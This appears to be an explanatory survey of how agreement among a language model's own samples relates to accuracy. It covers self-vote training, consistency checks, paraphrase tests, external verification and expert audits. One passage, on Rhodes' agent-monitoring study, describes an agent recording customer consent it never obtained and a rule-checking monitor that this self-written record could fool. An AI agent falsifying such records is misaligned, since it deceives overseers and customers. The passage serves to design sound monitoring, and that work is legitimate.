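Training a model to agree with itself can raise its accuracy without making the resulting agreement a good measure of accuracy. When Wilson and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on votes among its own answers, the gap between average reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15. When they based the rewards on true answers instead, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10.

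Even in that second run, where the rewards were correct, rising agreement was a misleading sign of better majority answers. The average share of responses that gave the most common answer rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, while the share of questions with a correct majority answer rose only from 34% to 37%.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *From the Inside Out* that agreement also outpaced accuracy when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement quickly reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time. Training on votes among the model's own answers raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%, though that model could have memorised the 30 answers.

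Training can also make agreement useless for finding errors. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, a reviewer with time to check 25 answers found 15 errors by choosing the low-agreement group. Now suppose training makes the model unanimous on every question without changing its majority answers. Accuracy per sample rises to 60%, the level of the old majority vote. But there is no longer a low-agreement group, so the reviewer has to choose at random and finds 10 errors on average. The reviewer could still identify the old group by sampling answers from a copy of the model saved before training.

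### Repairs that use only the model

Several fixes give weak majorities less influence. RESTRAIN, as described in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), replaces the single label with weighted ones and penalises low-confidence responses. The paper's own method accepts a majority answer as correct only when the consensus is strict, and otherwise relies more on marking answers as wrong. One reason for weighting is that a single majority label discards every minority answer, including correct ones (*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

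Such methods reduce the harm from close votes. On question A, weights in proportion to the votes would still favour the wrong answer by 0.5 to 0.4. A strict threshold would reject that majority at first, but it would accept an error that the model repeats in nine samples out of ten. The method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, which makes smaller updates when the majority is weak, matched or beat the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 combinations. It still collapsed in the AIME 2025 case, and they say it generally takes outside supervision to tell when the most common answer is wrong.

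Other repairs try to keep the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simplified model of training on one question that adds a pull towards equal probability for every answer. With ten possible answers, the initial favourite almost always wins if the pull is below 0.1 on their scale, and all ten become equally likely if it is above 0.28. At 0.09, the favourite ends up with 91% of the probability and each of the others with about 1%. If one of those others is correct, a batch of 64 samples will include it about half the time, so a separate checker could still find it. Voting would still choose the favourite, because a pull that treats all answers alike doesn't change their order.

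Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training by taking all the votes from the original model, so that the labels could not drift as the model changed. They also delayed collapse by training only on the third of questions with the highest agreement. But Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, votes from the original model gave only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for votes from the current model.

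### Repairs that add outside information

A few labeled problems can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers, and used them to find the point where accuracy peaked. Stopping there preserved most of the model's gains on other test sets.

Outside information can also come before the self-training. Rahman and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on written reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, keeping only reasoning that reached the correct answer. Majority-vote training then improved this model, though it had failed on the standard version. Training first on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

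Tools can add evidence during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model turns the reasoning in each response into a short program and runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes. Suppose five of ten responses give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and a verified response counts as five votes. If three of the right responses pass and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 16 votes to 5.

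Across five small models, this raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points over plain majority-vote training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 instead of 15.8%. Running the program adds information about the calculation that more samples from the model could not provide. But the program follows the response's own reasoning, so if all five wrong responses misread the question in the same way, their programs may reproduce the mistake and pass, in which case the wrong answer would win by 25 to 16.

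## What inconsistency proves, and what outside evidence adds

A model's samples can prove that some of its answers are wrong, but they can't establish by themselves that an answer is right. If a question has a single correct answer and a model answers 42 in one sample and 45 in another, at least one is wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes this asymmetry for two experts who take the same test. They can't both have a perfect score if they disagree on any question, but if they agree on every question, they could share any score from zero to perfect.

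### A ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement also limits how accurate the samples can be on average. For question i, let Cᵢ be the agreement and Aᵢ the share of samples that give the correct answer. No answer has a larger share than the most common one, so Aᵢ ≤ Cᵢ. Averaging over all questions gives

average accuracy ≤ average agreement.

If agreement averages 0.7, we can tell without labels that at least 30% of the samples are wrong, so accuracy is at most 70%. Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, because the most common answer to every question could be wrong. The upper limit applies only to single samples. A majority vote can exceed it, as on question B from the discussion of the jury theorem.

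The ceiling that agreement sets on accuracy can be far above the actual accuracy. On the GPQA science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with the majority answer, but that answer was correct on only 48% of the questions. Samples that matched a correct majority answer therefore made up at most 48% of the total. Even if the 11% that differed from the majority were all correct, single-sample accuracy was at most 59%, which is 30 points below the ceiling.

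Varying the question can lower the maximum accuracy that a model's answers allow. Suppose a model gives answer X in 90% of samples and Y in the rest, but the proportions reverse when someone rewords the question. Each wording alone allows an accuracy of up to 90%. Across both wordings, each answer makes up half the samples, so average accuracy is at most 50%. Stricter tests use this idea by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer, in the hope that a repeated error will change too.

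Disagreement can also show that a model used to grade other models' work is not accurate enough. Suppose a company requires two such judges to be right at least 85% of the time. One passes 80 of 100 answers and the other passes 40 of the same answers, so they disagree on at least 40. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one judge is wrong on 20 or more answers and fails the requirement. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops alarms of this kind that never give a false alarm. They don't identify the faulty judge, and they never go off when two judges give identical verdicts.

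### Logical relations between answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) extends the reasoning to answers to different questions. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations between answers and no labelled data.

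Consistency checks can find mistakes even in systems that outperform people. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tried this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

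Fluri and colleagues say that finding no consistency violations doesn't mean there are no errors. A chess engine that overrates a position and its mirror image equally would pass a consistency check, as would a model that refuses bail to everyone. The number of violations found also depends on how hard the testers look. On chess positions, an algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

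*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. It measures inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election will lose money to someone who bets against both. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

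The best of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 for the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. These correlations were calculated across forecasters, so they are better evidence for choosing a forecaster than for trusting a particular forecast. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

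Under the paper's conditions, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten consistency checks. It fails the best check, which requires the product of two answers to equal a third, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks it fails are the ones whose trading profits correlated most strongly with the Brier score on the news questions. But a forecaster can pass all ten and still be badly wrong, because any coherent set of probabilities passes, even one that bears little resemblance to the real world.

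Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the adjustment that Paleka and colleagues tried changes these to about 0.45 and 0.55, however likely the event actually is. On GPT-4o-mini, such adjustments improved consistency on the targeted checks, but they didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

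### Changing the wording or the context

Rewording a question can expose errors that depend on a particular phrasing, but only if the new wording means the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a procedure that discards paraphrases too close to the original, then checks in two stages that the rest keep its meaning. Human annotators who judged about 1,250 pairs reached 92–98% agreement, depending on the dataset. The remaining few percent matter when inconsistency is rare. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning and a model's answers differ on 8% of pairs, faulty paraphrases could explain half of the apparent errors.

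Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question unchanged but add a sentence before it that is on the same topic and irrelevant to the answer. For example, before a question about which record a singer released in 2019, they add that artists can release records in any year. They draw 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. Their cross-contextual consistency score, C3, is 1 minus a scaled distance between the two answer distributions. The table gives the AUROC of C3 and three alternatives, averaged over 16 models.

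| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated samples | Rewording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

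C3 did best on every benchmark, but it beat plain resampling by only 0.015 to 0.079. Rewording did worse than plain resampling throughout, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to paraphrases that change the meaning.

C3 doesn't detect a misconception that an irrelevant remark leaves unchanged. Among the statistics questions, where C3 was least informative, Wu and colleagues found a cluster that models tended to get wrong in the same way with or without the extra sentence. In principle, a model that guesses evenly among four options in both conditions would also get a perfect C3 score, because its distribution of answers is the same each time.

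### Related questions

Someone who knows a fact well usually knows related facts too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use this idea to measure how firmly a model knows something. Their score is

f × (g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ)^(1/m),

where f is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and each g is the share that answer one of m related questions correctly. If f is 1 and two related questions have shares of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.6.

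They then tried to make models abandon correct answers by showing them misleading documents or other agents that favoured a wrong answer. Pressure from other agents reduced one Qwen3 model's accuracy by 28.8% on roughly the third of facts with the lowest scores, compared with 17.6% on the third with the highest.

This score can't find errors in unlabelled answers because computing it requires the correct answers to all the questions. The experiment also covered only facts that the model initially got right every time. In a pilot test on 995 such facts, misleading context cut accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. The changed answers proved that the model had made errors, but those errors were in the new answers. A user who took instability as a sign that the original answer was wrong would have rejected many correct answers.

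Without an answer key, a user could still check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. That would catch an error such as a prize dated before the winner's birth. But if the model confuses two scientists, it may give the university, birth year and prizes of the wrong one, and those answers will all be consistent with each other.

### When a different answer is not an error

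Two different answers prove an error only if they answer the same question and only one can be right. Requests for advice often don't meet these conditions. Vardi and Sedoc therefore use changes in a recommendation to find out how broadly it holds, which they call its *epistemic warrant*. They assign one of four levels:

- *No warrant*: the recommendation changes when they repeat the question, reorder the options or reword it.
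- *Conditional warrant*: it survives those tests but changes in a more specific case.
- *Basic warrant*: it also holds in more specific cases but changes in a broader or neighbouring one.
- *Strong warrant*: it survives every test.

Suppose a model recommends laptops over tablets for college students but tablets for art students. Both recommendations may be sound, and the difference shows the user that the field of study matters. Even if the model changes its recommendation when asked the same question again, that may only mean the options are about equally good.

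Experts had set or confirmed the levels of 40 questions in advance. The assigned level matched the experts' level exactly for 30% of these questions with GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model on this measure, and for 60% with GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest. The other standard, agreement among people, is rougher, since people split about 14 to 8 when asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

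Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model's recommendations could all have strong warrant, including bad ones. They treat the level of warrant as one input to a decision, along with the stakes and how easily someone could reverse the result.

### Evidence from outside the model

All these tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so by the two-worlds argument they can't rule out a consistent error unless the question itself determines the answer. Outside evidence can help rule out such an error because it depends on something other than how the model tends to answer.

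Retrieval allows answers to be checked against documents. FActScore, for example, splits a long answer into separate claims and checks whether an external source supports each one. This can catch a misconception that a model repeats in every sample, unless the source contains the same misconception or is out of date. Running code can catch a calculation error or show that a program fails a test, but it covers only the inputs tried. A proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Later outcomes show whether a forecast was right, though often too late to help with the decision.

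A second model is only partly independent of the first, but it can still help. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that adding evidence from another model's hidden states made repeated errors easier to detect, because different models often repeat different errors.

A program's check also isn't outside evidence if it relies on the model's own records. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, studies software that monitors whether AI agents follow rules. One rule forbids an agent to record a customer's consent without obtaining it. The agent fills in the consent field, so a program that reads the field would only confirm that the agent is consistent with itself. Rhodes accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write.

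Rhodes had first tried accepting automated checks whose verdicts matched those of a language-model judge. Checks that matched the judge on trial cases also tended to match it on new ones, with agreement rising from 30% in the lowest group to 77% in the highest. But the share of rules that a program could settle did not rise steadily across these groups, ranging from 56% to 79%. Matching the judge showed that a check was reproducible but did not show that it suited the rule.

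### Auditing high-agreement answers

When no automatic check exists, experts can label a small random sample. Suppose a firm uses a model to answer tax questions and wants to accept every answer with agreement of at least 0.8. It draws 200 of these answers at random, and its experts find that 30 are wrong, or 15%. The 95% interval for the error rate is approximately

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05,

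or 10% to 20%. If the filter accepts 10,000 answers, the firm should expect between 1,000 and 2,000 errors among them. Checking 800 answers instead of 200 would halve the width of the interval. If the experts had found no errors in 200 answers, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, because a sample that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time at that rate.

The audit estimates the risk of accepting these answers, but it doesn't show whether agreement is a useful filter. To find out, the firm also needs to check a random sample of the answers it would reject. If 15% of those are wrong too, the filter is no better than discarding answers at random.

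The sample must come from the same task. C3 was far more informative about arithmetic than about high-school statistics, so an audit of arithmetic answers would be a poor guide to answers about tax law. A new model, prompt or temperature also requires a new audit, since any of them can change both the answers and how often they agree.

Sometimes experts can't label every answer. Suppose they judge 150 of the 200 answers right and 30 wrong but can't settle the other 20. The error rate in the sample is then between 15% and 25%. Leaving out the unsettled answers would give 17%, but this assumes they are wrong as often as the rest, and their questions may well be harder.

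If experts can label very few answers, they may still be able to check parts of them, such as a citation, a calculation or one step of an argument. These checks can reveal errors, but an answer can still have a wrong conclusion when the checked parts are correct. The firm could also add questions whose answers it already knows, although these may be easier than the real ones. For forecasts, it can wait for the outcomes. If none of this is possible, the firm has no sound estimate of the error rate and shouldn't rely on agreement alone for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

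Replacing the experts with a panel of models brings back the original problem, because models can agree on a wrong answer. When Rhodes gave four models more detailed instructions for deciding which regulatory requirements a program could settle, the models became unanimous on 71 requirements they had previously disputed. Only 57.7% of these verdicts were right, compared with 88.8% of those that were unanimous without the extra instructions. The instructions helped somewhat, since a majority vote without them was right on 49.3% of the same 71. But always answering that a program could settle the requirement would have been right on 74.6%. These figures are approximate because the answer key also came from a language model.

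### What each signal is good for

A signal too weak to justify accepting an answer can still help people decide what to check first, or when to stop drawing samples.

| Signal | Flag an error | Rank answers or allocate effort | Accept an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers to the same question | Yes, but not which answer is wrong | Yes | No |
| High agreement, including across wordings and contexts | No | Often | Only after an audit |
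| Confidence scores | No | Often, depending on the model | Only after an audit |
| Probes trained on labels | No | On questions like the training ones | Only after an audit |
| Proof checkers, tests and later outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for what they cover |

Ranking answers for review requires only that the answers reviewers see first have a higher error rate than the rest. Accepting an answer without review requires an error rate low enough for the purpose. An error rate of 10–20% might be tolerable for suggesting search terms, but not for setting drug doses.
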